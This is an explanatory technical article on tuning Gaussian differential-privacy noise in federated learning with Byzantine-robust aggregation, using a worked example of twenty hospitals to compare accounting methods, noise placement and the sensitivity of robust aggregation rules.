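# Gaussian noise for differential privacy in federated learning with robust aggregation: noise scale, Byzantine tolerance and number of rounds

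## Federated training with private data and unreliable clients

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, keeps its records and sends a central server only an update, a list of numbers describing how the model should change to fit those records better. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved model. Google uses the method for its mobile keyboard, with phones as the clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists uses for groups of organisations, including drug discovery, medical imaging and reinsurance.

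Keeping records with the client is not enough to make them private, because each model update contains traces of the data used to compute it. The server also cannot check that a client computed its update honestly, because it never sees the data. Random noise, usually Gaussian, can hide the traces, and a robust aggregation rule, which the server uses instead of a plain average, can limit the harm from false updates. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) argues that banks and hospitals need both protections because the server and some of the clients may not be fully trustworthy.

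### One round of training

The model's parameters form a vector θ of d numbers. At the start of round t, the server sends the current parameters θ_t to the n clients. Each client computes a gradient for each of its m records. The gradient is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the model's error on that record increases fastest, so moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction reduces the error.

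Before averaging these gradients the client clips them. A gradient v that is longer than a threshold C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, by the formula that Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, also use:

clip(v, C) = v · min{1, C/‖v‖}

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 is scaled down to length 1, and one of length 0.3 is unchanged. Clipping distorts the average somewhat, because records with the longest gradients count for less. But without it, a single odd record could dominate the update, and no fixed amount of noise would reliably hide that record.

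The client then averages its m clipped gradients and sends the result, with noise already added if hiding the data is the client's job. The server feeds the n vectors it receives into its aggregation rule, obtains one vector R_t, and updates the model:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ · R_t

The learning rate γ sets the step size. The next round starts from θ_{t+1}, and training stops after T rounds. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly the same loop, with clients adding the noise. It assumes that gradients have bounded norm, whereas a real system would clip them.

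In federated learning on phones, the server picks a few hundred or a few thousand devices per round from a population of millions, and each device may take several training steps before it reports. Federations of organisations typically have between 2 and 100 clients, according to Avent and colleagues, and nearly all of them are available in every round. These clients can also store state between rounds. Combining noise with robust aggregation matters most in these small federations, where one bad client among a few dozen is a sizeable share.

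### What one false update can do

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything to the server. The term comes from distributed computing and covers accident as well as malice. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists hardware and software bugs, corrupted data, network delays and deliberate attackers. The server is given at most an upper limit f on the number of such clients, not their identities.

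A single Byzantine client can defeat plain averaging. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients, four of them honest. The honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which have a mean of 1.05. The fifth client wants the server's average to be −10, so it multiplies that target by five, subtracts the honest sum of 4.2, and sends −54.2. The server then computes (4.2 − 54.2)/5 = −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that whenever the server combines updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can force any result. A client that does not know them cannot hit a target exactly, but it can still wreck the model by sending an enormous update.

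Clipping doesn't protect against Byzantine clients here, because the clients do the clipping themselves and a Byzantine client can skip it. If the server clipped again on receipt, it would limit the damage but not prevent it. For example, if 4 of 20 clients each sent the same vector of length 1, they would add a vector of length 0.2 to the average. Late in training, when honest gradients are small and partly cancel, that can be more than the honest clients contribute.

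A robust rule does not use fixed weights. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the n values separately for each parameter. In the example, the median of the five numbers is 1.0. If the fifth client had sent a million, the median would have been 1.1, and no value it sent could move the result outside the range from 1.0 to 1.1. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the median always lies within the range of the honest values as long as more than half of the values are honest. The condition f < n/2 is needed because, if half the clients or more are Byzantine, they can pose as an honest group with different data, and the server cannot tell which group to believe.

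### The meaning of ε and δ

Unprotected updates can reveal much of a client's training data. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) attacked networks whose first layer is fully connected, meaning every input feeds every neuron. They recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, by observing one round of honest training. A client that averages over thousands of records obscures each record far more than these batches do, but averaging does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

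Differential privacy does supply a guarantee, and it holds whatever method the observer uses and whatever the observer already knows. Take a dataset D and a neighbouring dataset D′ which differs from it in one contribution. Let A be the training procedure, which is random because it includes noise. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

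Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely had that one contribution been different. The factor e^ε measures how much the two probabilities can differ. *Differential Privacy* (Danger, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that becomes three times as likely when one row is added to or removed from the data, which corresponds to ε of about 1.1. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4.

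Danger also converts the factor into a bound on an observer's beliefs. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts out 50% sure of some fact about a person can be at most 88% sure after seeing the output at ε = 2, and one who starts at 1% can reach about 7%. Only the strongest attack the mathematics allows would reach these limits, but the guarantee is still weaker than an ε of 2 may suggest.

The term δ allows for rare outputs that exceed the factor set by ε. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition. Danger advises keeping δ far below one divided by the number of contributors. There is no comparable rule for ε. Gary Howarth, an author of the 2025 guidelines on differential privacy from NIST, the US standards institute, says that the balance between privacy and usefulness has no simple answer and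 must be worked out for each application.

The privacy budget (ε, δ) must cover everything the observer sees over the whole run. If the server is the observer, the output A(D) includes all T updates that a client sends. Each update depends on the same records, so leakage accumulates, and a fixed total budget leaves less for each round as the number of rounds grows.

### Records or clients

The definition does not specify what counts as "one contribution", and this choice matters more than a modest change in ε. Under record-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in a single record. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) uses the version in which one record replaces another, keeping the dataset size fixed. Under client-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in everything one client holds, and *Giskard* (2026) defines them by adding or removing the client's whole dataset. A replacement is a removal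 followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes roughly 2ε for replacing one. Readers comparing two systems by ε should first check which definition each uses.

Record-level privacy protects a patient who appears once in a hospital's data. Protection is weaker for a patient with three records, because ε triples, for example from 2 to 6, and δ also grows. The guarantee does not protect facts about the hospital as a whole. Xiang and colleagues describe a specialised hospital whose records resemble one another, so the pattern they share can still be recovered when the noise is sized for one record.

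Client-level privacy would cover that signature, but it requires much more noise. The noise must hide the replacement of a client's entire update, which can cause a change up to m times as large as replacing one clipped record. With millions of phones and a trusted server, this much noise is tolerable because each phone contributes a tiny part of the total. With twenty hospitals it usually is not, which is the practical reason for working at record level there despite the weaker protection.

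### Who is curious and who may be malicious

A curious party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. The server can learn the most because it receives each client's update separately. The other clients see the new model at the start of every round. The public or an outside auditor may see only the finished model.

Allouah and colleagues protect each honest client against the server and the other clients, so each client must add noise to its update before sending it. Xiang and colleagues trust the server, arguing that in healthcare and finance it is a legally accountable intermediary, and guard only against curious clients and outside auditors. The server can therefore add the noise after aggregation. Trust in the server also affects how privacy interacts with robustness. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two help each other when the server is not curious,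 and prove that they conflict when it is.

In both papers, only clients can be malicious. Up to f of them may lie, collude and adapt their lies as training goes on. Boudou and colleagues let malicious clients eavesdrop on all traffic between honest clients and the server, whereas Xiang and colleagues let them learn about honest data only through what the server publishes. It is safer to plan for the stronger attacker, because one who can see the honest updates can imitate their size and spread. All three groups assume that the server runs the protocol correctly. No aggregation rule would protect against a malicious server, which could ignore the rule and output any model it chose.

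### Why noise makes lies harder to spot

The server cannot inspect the clients' data to identify false updates, so robust aggregation rules rely, in one way or another, on how far each update is from the rest. Privacy noise spreads out all the updates, including the honest ones.

If the four honest clients in the five-client example add noise of −4.0, −0.6, +1.0 and +3.6 to their values, the server receives −3.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 4.9 from them. The noise happens to cancel in the sum, so the honest mean is still 1.05. But the fifth client can now move the median anywhere between 0.4 and 2.1, a range seventeen times as wide as before. It can do this without sending a conspicuous value. For example, sending 3, which is well inside the range of the honest values, gives a median of 2.1. Plain averaging would handle the noise much better, since independent draws tend to cancel, but a single Byzantine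 client can defeat it.

The problem is worse in real models because noise is added to every one of the d parameters. The resulting noise vector is about √d times as long as the noise in a single parameter, so noise that looks negligible in any one coordinate can be larger in norm than the whole gradient. Differences between the clients' data also spread out the honest updates, even without privacy. The noise adds to this spread by an amount that depends on the designer's choices, since a tighter privacy budget or more rounds under the same budget require more noise.

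### Twenty hospitals

We illustrate these choices with a numerical example in which twenty hospitals train a model together. Later calculations use the values below except where we vary one of them.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | n | 20 |
| Byzantine clients, at most | f | 4 |
| Records per client | m | 10,000 |
| Model parameters | d | 10,000 |
| Clipping threshold for each record's gradient | C | 1 |
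| Records each client uses per round | – | all 10,000 |
| Rounds | T | 100 |
| Privacy budget for the whole run, record level | (ε, δ) | (2, 0.00001) |

At most 4 of the 20 hospitals may be dishonest, well below the 9 that the limit f < n/2 allows. Every hospital uses all its records in every round, so there is no sampling randomness, and honest updates differ only because of the privacy noise and differences in the hospitals' data. Each patient's record therefore influences 100 successive updates, whose combined privacy loss must fit within a single privacy budget.

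δ is a tenth of 1/m, which is reasonable if each hospital counts only its own 10,000 records. If the count includes all 200,000 records in the federation, a smaller δ would be better, perhaps 0.000001. This would raise the required noise by only about 10%, because the noise grows slowly as δ shrinks.

The model is deliberately small. A linear classifier with 1,000 input features and ten classes has 10,000 weights, and most neural networks have far more. With m, C, T and the privacy budget unchanged, a larger model would need the same noise per parameter, added to more parameters.

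## Setting the noise for a privacy budget and a number of rounds

Each of the twenty hospitals will send 100 noisy updates, and together these may use up a privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. To find the right amount of noise, a hospital works through four steps:

1. Clip the gradient of every record to length C.
2. Work out the sensitivity, which is the most that replacing one record can change the average of the clipped gradients.
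3. Choose a noise multiplier. The noise scale σ_DP is the multiplier times the sensitivity.
4. Add up the privacy loss over all T rounds with a privacy accountant. If the total exceeds the budget, return to step 3 and raise the multiplier.

Steps 2 to 4 use only m, C, T, ε and δ, so the hospitals can set the noise scale before training starts, without using any data. The calculation below assumes that each hospital adds noise to its own update. A trusted server could add noise after aggregation instead, but then the sensitivity would be that of the aggregation rule, which Xiang and colleagues point out is often high for robust rules.

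### Clipping and sensitivity

Replacing a record swaps one clipped gradient for another. Each has length at most C, so the two differ by at most 2C, which happens when both have length C and point in opposite directions. Averaging over m records divides this by m, so the sensitivity is Δ = 2C/m, or 0.0002 for a hospital with 10,000 records and C = 1. Allouah and colleagues use the same argument for a client that averages over a random batch of b records, where Δ = 2C/b. With a batch of 100 and the same C, the sensitivity is 0.02, a hundred times as large, because each record makes up more of the average.

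The hospital has to clip each record's gradient before averaging. If it averaged the raw gradients and clipped the result, one extreme record could reverse the direction of the clipped average. The sensitivity would then be 2C, 10,000 times larger than with per-record clipping. This is an easy mistake to make because training software normally returns only the averaged gradient.

If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, and the hospital still divides by the same m, the sensitivity is only C/m. The same noise then corresponds to a multiplier twice as large. A published multiplier therefore depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets, as a published ε does.

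### The privacy loss of one update

Suppose an observer receives one noisy update and wants to know whether it came from dataset D or its neighbour D′. The natural measure of the evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the update's probability under D to its probability under D′. Steinke (2022) calls this the privacy loss in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. It is random because the noise is random. The update satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, and δ = 0 if the loss never exceeds ε.

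With Gaussian noise the privacy loss is itself Gaussian. Its mean is

ρ = Δ²/(2σ_DP²)

and its variance is 2ρ, so this one number describes all the leakage. A Gaussian variable has no upper limit, which is why Gaussian noise can never achieve δ = 0.

The textbook noise scale for a single release is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, but its proof covers only ε below 1. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) showed that this formula adds more noise than necessary when ε is small and too little when ε is large enough. The shortfall at large ε arises because the prescribed noise shrinks like 1/ε, while the noise needed shrinks no faster than 1/√ε. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) identifies combinations of ε and δ for which two textbook versions of the formula do not provide the promised privacy.

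Balle and Wang replaced the formula with an exact condition. A Gaussian release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The first term is the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The second is e^ε times the probability of the same outputs under the neighbouring dataset, which the definition of differential privacy permits. The usual proofs keep only the first term and then replace it with a rough upper bound, and both shortcuts cost noise. The condition has no closed solution for σ, but a binary search finds it in a moment.

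### Why the noise grows as √T

The privacy losses of independent releases add up. If each of T rounds has a Gaussian loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, the total has mean Tρ and variance 2Tρ. This is exactly the loss of a single release with the same sensitivity and noise smaller by a factor of √T:

Δ²/(2(σ/√T)²) = T · Δ²/(2σ²) = Tρ

Geometrically, the T updates form a single vector with T·d entries. Replacing a record changes each update by at most Δ, so by Pythagoras it changes the whole vector by at most √(T · Δ²) = √T · Δ. The hospital has in effect made one release with sensitivity √T · Δ. *Improved Matrix Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2021) reaches the same result from the exact condition, which holds for T rounds when Δ is replaced by √T · Δ.

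The sum holds even though the gradients in round 2 depend on the model from round 1. Steinke proves that the accounting remains valid when each step uses the outputs of earlier ones, provided that each step would be private whatever those outputs were. Clipping and fresh noise ensure this in every round. Whatever the client or the server later computes from the noisy updates causes no further privacy loss. Allouah and colleagues rely on this for client momentum, which their clients compute from gradients that already contain the noise.

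It is convenient to collect everything in one number,

μ = √T · Δ/σ_DP

which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses as a privacy measure in its own right. That work also proves a central limit theorem: the losses of many very private steps add up to something close to a Gaussian loss even if the individual steps use other kinds of noise. For a given δ, each total ε corresponds to one largest permissible μ. Rearranging gives σ_DP = √T · Δ/μ, so with a fixed total budget the noise in every round must grow as √T. Four times as many rounds need twice the noise.

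If a hospital leaves its noise unchanged and trains for longer, the guarantee weakens. With σ_DP = 0.0048, the exact condition gives a total ε of 1.63 after 100 rounds and 3.55 after 400.

### Three kinds of accounting

The oldest method, simple composition, adds up the ε values of all the rounds and does the same for the δ values. Steinke shows that no better general rule exists for mechanisms with δ = 0, but also that the worst case is extremely rare. In his example, which uses noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharper-peaked alternative to the Gaussian), the leakage reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^−k. For 100 rounds this is about 10^−30, far less than any δ in use. Accepting a small δ therefore allows a much smaller total ε.

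With simple composition, each hospital would give every round a budget of ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0000001. Even if it applied the exact condition within each round, it would need a noise scale of about 0.038. The noise would also grow in proportion to T, when growth in proportion to √T is enough.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy keeps track of ρ instead. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ if the tail of its privacy loss is no heavier than that of a Gaussian loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The ρ values of the rounds add up, and a single conversion at the end turns the total into the usual two numbers:

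ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Rényi differential privacy is more flexible and records the loss as a curve over a parameter α > 1. For Gaussian noise the curve is αρ per round. The accountant sums the curves over all rounds, adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and picks the α that gives the smallest ε. When every record takes part in every round, the best α gives the conversion formula above, so the two methods agree exactly. When clients use random batches, Rényi accounting gives tighter results.

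The third option is the exact condition with √T · Δ in place of Δ. It applies whenever all the noise is Gaussian, independent between rounds, and added to averages over all the records, as in the hospital example. Steinke proves that no smaller δ is possible for a given ε, as long as some record could shift every update by the full sensitivity. Few real records would do this, so the actual leakage is usually lower, but a guarantee must cover the worst case.

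### The noise for the twenty hospitals

Boudou and colleagues give a closed formula for this setting:

σ_DP = 2C√(2T ln(1/δ))/(mε)

It comes from the conversion formula without its first term. Setting ε = 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives a total ρ of ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)), and solving for the noise gives the expression above. For the hospitals ln(1/δ) is 11.51, so the square root is √(2 × 100 × 11.51) = 47.99 and

σ_DP = 2 × 47.99/(10,000 × 2) = 0.0048

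This is 24 times the sensitivity, so the noise multiplier is 24.

The formula's noise scale of 0.0048 meets the budget of ε = 2 here, although an accountant based on the simple conversion gives ε = 2.09. That figure is the sum of the total ρ, 0.0869, and the conversion's second term, which is exactly 2. Under this conversion, the hospitals would need a noise scale of 0.0050 to bring ε down to 2. The excess comes entirely from slack in the conversion. A sharper conversion that Steinke also proves gives ε = 1.77 for the same noise, and the exact condition gives 1.63.

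How much noise does the exact condition require? Try μ = 0.5. The two arguments of Φ are 0.25 − 4 = −3.75 and −0.25 − 4 = −4.25, and the left-hand side is

0.0000884 − 7.389 × 0.0000107 = 0.0000094

This is just below the permitted 0.00001, so μ can be slightly larger, and the search ends at 0.5016. The noise scale is √100 × 0.0002/0.5016 = 0.0040, and the multiplier is 20. Exact accounting gives 31% less noise variance than the closed formula for the same privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang found reductions of at least a third over the textbook formula for single releases.

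The table shows the noise scale that each method prescribes for a total of ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001.

| Rounds T | Simple composition | Zero-concentrated, simple conversion | Closed formula | Exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0080 |
| 1,600 | 0.60 | 0.0200 | 0.0192 | 0.0160 |

The choice among the last three columns matters much less than the number of rounds. With 10,000 parameters, the length of the noise vector is about 100 times the noise scale. By the closed formula, this length is 0.48 at T = 100 and 1.92 at T = 1,600, while the average of the clipped gradients has length at most 1.

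Later calculations use 0.0048 because it comes from a formula that readers can check by hand and that errs toward more noise than needed. A real deployment should use the smaller value from exact accounting. Boudou and colleagues state the closed formula without an upper bound on ε, but at δ = 0.00001 it gives too little noise once ε reaches about 8, for the same reason that the textbook formula fails.

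### Random batches and the noise floor

So far every hospital has used all its records in every round. On larger datasets clients usually draw a random batch of b records instead, which saves computation. It also helps privacy, because an observer doesn't know whether a given record was in the batch. Steinke gives the basic result. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and each record takes part with probability p, the combination satisfies the definition with

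ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ

For small ε this is close to pε. With p = 0.01, a round with ε = 1 costs only about 0.017.

This looks like a large gain, but most of it only makes up for the higher sensitivity of a small batch. A batch of 100 out of 10,000 records raises the sensitivity by a factor of 100 and lowers the leakage per round by about the same factor. Allouah and colleagues' condition shows the cancellation. For sufficiently small batches and some constant k, their algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

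σ_DP ≥ k · (2C/b) · max{1, b√(T ln(1/δ))/(mε)}

When the second entry in the braces is larger, the noise scale is a constant times 2C√(T ln(1/δ))/(mε). It still grows as √T and does not depend on the batch size b.

When the second entry is below 1, the noise sits at a floor of k · 2C/b, whatever the number of rounds. Additional rounds then need no additional noise until T reaches

T = (mε/b)²/ln(1/δ)

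For the hospitals this is about 3,500 rounds with batches of 100 and about 35 with batches of 1,000.

The floor exists because sampling protects a record only while the record stays out of the batch. Over 100 rounds with p = 0.01, a record has a 63% chance of entering at least one batch. Its chance in a single round is 1%, a thousand times δ, so δ is too small to cover the event. The noise in each round must therefore be enough on its own to hide a record that is in the batch, which requires a noise scale of roughly the batch sensitivity.

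The constant k has no stated value, so the condition shows how the noise scales but not how much to add. Allouah and colleagues provide the full Rényi calculation, which does. For the hospitals, with b = 100 and σ_DP = 0.02, it gives a total ε of 1.90 after 100 rounds and 2.72 after 400. To keep ε at 2, the noise has to rise from about 0.019 for 100 rounds to about 0.025 for 400. In practice, then, the noise floor rises slowly with the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds need about 30% more noise, compared with 100% more under the √T law.

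At 100 rounds, however, hospitals using random batches need about four times the noise they would need if they used all their records (0.019 against 0.0048). Random batches are unlikely to reduce the noise for hospitals that can compute full gradients.

Three conditions apply before a client may claim this amplification:

- **The batches must be random and secret.** A client that works through its records in a fixed order, or tells the server which ones it used, gets no benefit. Steinke adds that the records must enter more or less independently. Using the whole dataset with probability p and nothing otherwise does not count.
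- **The sampling method must match the definition of neighbouring datasets.** Batches of a fixed size fit the replacement of a record. Poisson sampling, in which each record enters independently with probability p, fits adding or removing one. An accountant written for one combination can give a wrong answer for the other.
- **The accountant must follow the privacy loss through all the rounds before it converts to (ε, δ).** Converting after each round is valid but wasteful. As Steinke shows, it brings in the factor √ln(1/δ) twice, once for the Gaussian noise and once for the composition.

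### Noise correlated across rounds

Random sampling is hard to arrange when clients drop out unpredictably, as phones do. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes an alternative by Kairouz and colleagues that needs no sampling, DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). The noise it adds in each round depends partly on the noise from earlier rounds, so some of it cancels as training goes on.

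The idea works because the model after t rounds depends on the sum of all the updates so far, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any single update. Suppose training has 1,024 rounds and each record takes part in only one. Independent noise then needs a standard deviation of Δ/μ per round, but its sum over all the rounds has a standard deviation of 32Δ/μ.

A tree gives more accurate running sums than adding independent noise in each round. It groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and adds noise once to the total of each block. Each record falls into 11 blocks, one of each size, so each block needs noise of √11 · Δ/μ. Any running sum combines at most 10 blocks, so its noise is at most √110 · Δ/μ, or about 10.5Δ/μ. This is about a third of the error from independent noise, and the gap widens with T because the tree's error grows with log T and the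 independent error with √T.

Matrix factorisation generalises the tree mechanism. The noise in round i is a weighted combination of i independent Gaussian vectors, and a matrix holds the weights. Engineers can optimise the matrix for the expected pattern of client participation. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) traces the work from the tree mechanisms of 2010 to the better factorisations of recent years. The accounting treats the whole run as one large Gaussian release, and computing a privacy loss for each round and adding the losses up is no longer valid.

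The gain from correlated noise depends on how often each record takes part, and it is almost zero for the hospitals because every record enters all 100 rounds. If replacing a record shifts every update by Δ in the same direction, the sum of the T updates shifts by TΔ, and releasing only that sum would require noise with standard deviation TΔ/μ. Independent noise with σ_DP = √T · Δ/μ in each round adds up to the same amount, √T · √T · Δ/μ = TΔ/μ. Correlation therefore cannot make the final sum less noisy, although it can make the earlier models somewhat less noisy.

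Correlating the noise across rounds can't reduce the average noise variance of the individual updates. Let Σ be the T × T covariance matrix of the noise across rounds in one coordinate. A record may shift each update by +Δ or −Δ in that coordinate, and privacy requires vᵀΣ⁻¹v ≤ μ² for every such pattern of shifts v. Averaging the left-hand side over all sign patterns gives Δ² tr(Σ⁻¹), so tr(Σ⁻¹) ≤ μ²/Δ². Since tr(Σ) tr(Σ⁻¹) ≥ T², the average variance per round, tr(Σ)/T, is at least TΔ²/μ², which independent noise already achieves.

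That second limit matters for robustness because an aggregation rule such as the median compares updates within a single round. Correlating the noise can reduce the noise in the model when records take part rarely, but each update is still at least as noisy as with independent noise. The cancellation also requires the updates to be simply added. If a robust rule discards a client's update in round 7 but accepts the client's update in round 8, the noise added in round 8 to cancel the round 7 noise stays in the model.

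A search for preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none that combine noise correlated across rounds with Byzantine-robust aggregation. The search may have missed some, but for now designers should assume that no published analysis covers the combination. The next section covers noise correlated between clients within a round, which is a separate technique.

### Accounting errors that void the guarantee

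The most common error is to report the ε of one round as the ε of the whole run. Suppose the hospitals set the noise so that each round satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. The noise scale would be 0.0004, a tenth of what the exact condition requires for the whole run to satisfy the same ε and δ. After 100 rounds, the total ε is about 33 at the same δ. The factor e^33 is about 200 trillion, so the guarantee puts no meaningful limit on what an observer can learn.

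This error is easy to miss in the literature on privacy with robustness. Allouah and colleagues list four papers from 2021 and 2022 that analyse only per-step privacy. In November 2026, Xiang and colleagues could still name only a few works with guarantees for many rounds. Two of these, by Allouah and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, give record-level guarantees, but Gu and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. When a paper reports a small ε, readers can check whether T appears in the privacy theorem. If it doesn't, they can compute μ = √T/z from the noise multiplier z, provided that clients use all their records.

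Confusing record-level with client-level privacy can be worse. The sensitivity is 2C/m at record level and 2C at client level. By the closed formula, each hospital adding its own noise would need a noise scale of 48 to reach ε = 2 at client level, 10,000 times the record-level value of 0.0048. A hospital that adds 0.0048 and claims "ε = 2 for every participant" has protected its individual records but has practically no protection as a participant.

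Patients with several records fall in between. For a patient with three records, Danger's rule triples ε but leaves δ unchanged, which understates the privacy loss. Steinke's version multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε even for a change of two records. If the hospitals use the exact noise scale of 0.0040, the patient with three records has an ε of about 7.1 at δ = 0.00001, rather than the 6 that tripling gives. A hospital that knows most patients have about three records should treat the patient as the unit of privacy and clip each patient's combined gradient.

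The last common error is to tune on the private data without counting the trial runs toward the privacy budget. Each run sends another set of updates computed from the same records, so composition applies across runs as it does across rounds. Suppose the hospitals try five learning rates, each in a full run with ε = 2, and keep the best model. The server has then received 500 noisy updates from each hospital, and the total ε is about 5.0. To keep the total at 2, the hospitals would have to raise the noise in every run by a factor of √5, from 0.0040 to 0.0089. They could also tune on public or synthetic data, which uses none of the privacy budget, or fix the settings in advance and accept a model that may be less well tuned.

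## Deciding where the noise is added and who must be trusted

The noise scale of 0.0048 applies when each hospital adds noise to its own update, so no one else sees the update without noise. Other arrangements leave much less noise in the model, but they require the hospitals to trust a server, an encryption protocol or one another. They also change what the aggregation rule receives, which affects how easily a false update can get past it.

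The table compares the arrangements for the twenty hospitals, all at ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 per record over 100 rounds. Noise is the standard deviation in each coordinate.

| Arrangement | Whom the hospitals must trust | Noise in each update the rule receives | Noise left in the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | nobody | 0.0048 | 0.0012 |
| Central noise, clipped average | the server | none | 0.00024 |
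| Central noise, trimmed mean | the server | none | 0.0004 |
| Central noise, median | the server | none | 0.0024 |
| Split noise, encrypted sum | the encryption and the 16 honest hospitals | the server receives only the sum | 0.00027 |
| Correlated noise, no collusion with the server | all 20 hospitals to keep secrets from the server | 0.0052 | 0.0006 |
| Correlated noise, four hospitals collude with the server | the 16 honest hospitals | 0.0074 | 0.0009 |

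For local and correlated noise, the errors in the last column hold only if the rule averages exactly the 16 honest updates. No real rule can do that reliably, so the actual error is larger.

### Local noise

With local noise, a hospital's privacy depends only on its own behaviour, because the server, the other hospitals and anyone listening on the network see only the noisy update.

The drawback is that every hospital adds enough noise to hide a record without relying on the others' noise. Averaging 16 independent draws reduces the noise from 0.0048 to 0.0012, but a trusted server could achieve 0.00024 by adding noise once.

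Robust rules handle this noise worse than averaging does. When nobody cheats, the median of n values with independent Gaussian noise has an error of about 1.25σ/√n, only 25% more than the average. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) overstates the difference in that case. It argues that if people add Gaussian noise to their incomes in a census, the median, unlike the average, does not reduce the individual noise even in a large population.

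The argument does hold once some participants lie. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and all send very large values, the median sits at about the 62nd percentile of the honest values, which is 0.3σ above their centre. Adding clients does not reduce this shift if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. For the hospitals, the shift is about 0.0015 in every coordinate, more than the 0.0012 of noise left in the honest mean.

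### Why a robust rule needs more central noise

A trusted server can collect updates without noise, aggregate them and add noise once to the result. The noise must then hide the largest change that one record can make to the aggregate, and the size of that change depends on the aggregation rule.

If each of n clients sends a vector clipped to length C, replacing one client's vector moves the plain average by at most 2C/n. At record level, replacing one record moves a hospital's update by at most 2C/m = 0.0002 and the average of twenty updates by at most 0.00001. The server needs a noise scale 24 times that, or 0.00024.

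Averaging n values divides the effect of changing one of them by n, but the sensitivity of a median does not shrink as n grows. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) illustrates this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing one of them by 1 moves the average by 0.2 but can move the median by 1.

The same thing happens with clipped updates. Suppose C = 1 and five clients send −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the median is −1. If one client switches from −1 to +1, the median rises by 2C to +1, while the average rises by only 2C/5, or 0.4.

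The trimmed mean's sensitivity lies between those of the mean and the median. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. If one input rises, no entry in the sorted list decreases, and the increases across all entries add up to the size of that rise. In the worst case, the whole increase occurs among the kept values, so the trimmed mean moves by at most the rise divided by n − 2f. Its sensitivity is therefore 2C/(n − 2f), compared with 2C/n for the mean. The median of an odd number of values keeps a single entry, so its sensitivity is 2C.

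With 20 hospitals and f = 4, the trimmed mean keeps 12 values. Its record-level sensitivity is 0.0002/12, so the server needs to add noise of 0.0004, not much more than for the average. The median of 20 values averages the middle two, so it needs noise of 0.0024. If the hospitals added local noise instead and the server took the median of the noisy updates, noise of roughly 0.0013 would remain, at least without an attack, so a trusted server brings no benefit with the median.

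Rules that select clients are even worse. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, outputs the single update closest to its neighbours. If two updates are almost tied, changing one record can switch which update Krum outputs, and two updates of length 1 can be 2 apart. The record-level sensitivity is then 2C, as if the hospital held only one record, and the required noise is 48 per coordinate.

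### DP-BREM

Gu and colleagues designed DP-BREM so that the server's rule limits Byzantine clients but has the sensitivity of an average. It builds on an existing robust method, learning from history, which relies on client momentum, a running average of a client's own past gradients. Momentum smooths out random variation between honest clients, so small lies that a Byzantine client repeats every round stand out more. One round has five steps:

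1. Each client clips every record's gradient to length C and averages the results over a batch.
2. It updates its momentum, m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_{t−1}, where g_t is the new average and β lies between 0 and 1, and sends m_t to the server without noise.
3. The server subtracts last round's aggregate from each client's momentum and clips the difference to a second threshold, τ.
4. It adds up the clipped differences and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.
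5. It divides by the number of clients and adds the result to last round's aggregate, which gives the new aggregate.

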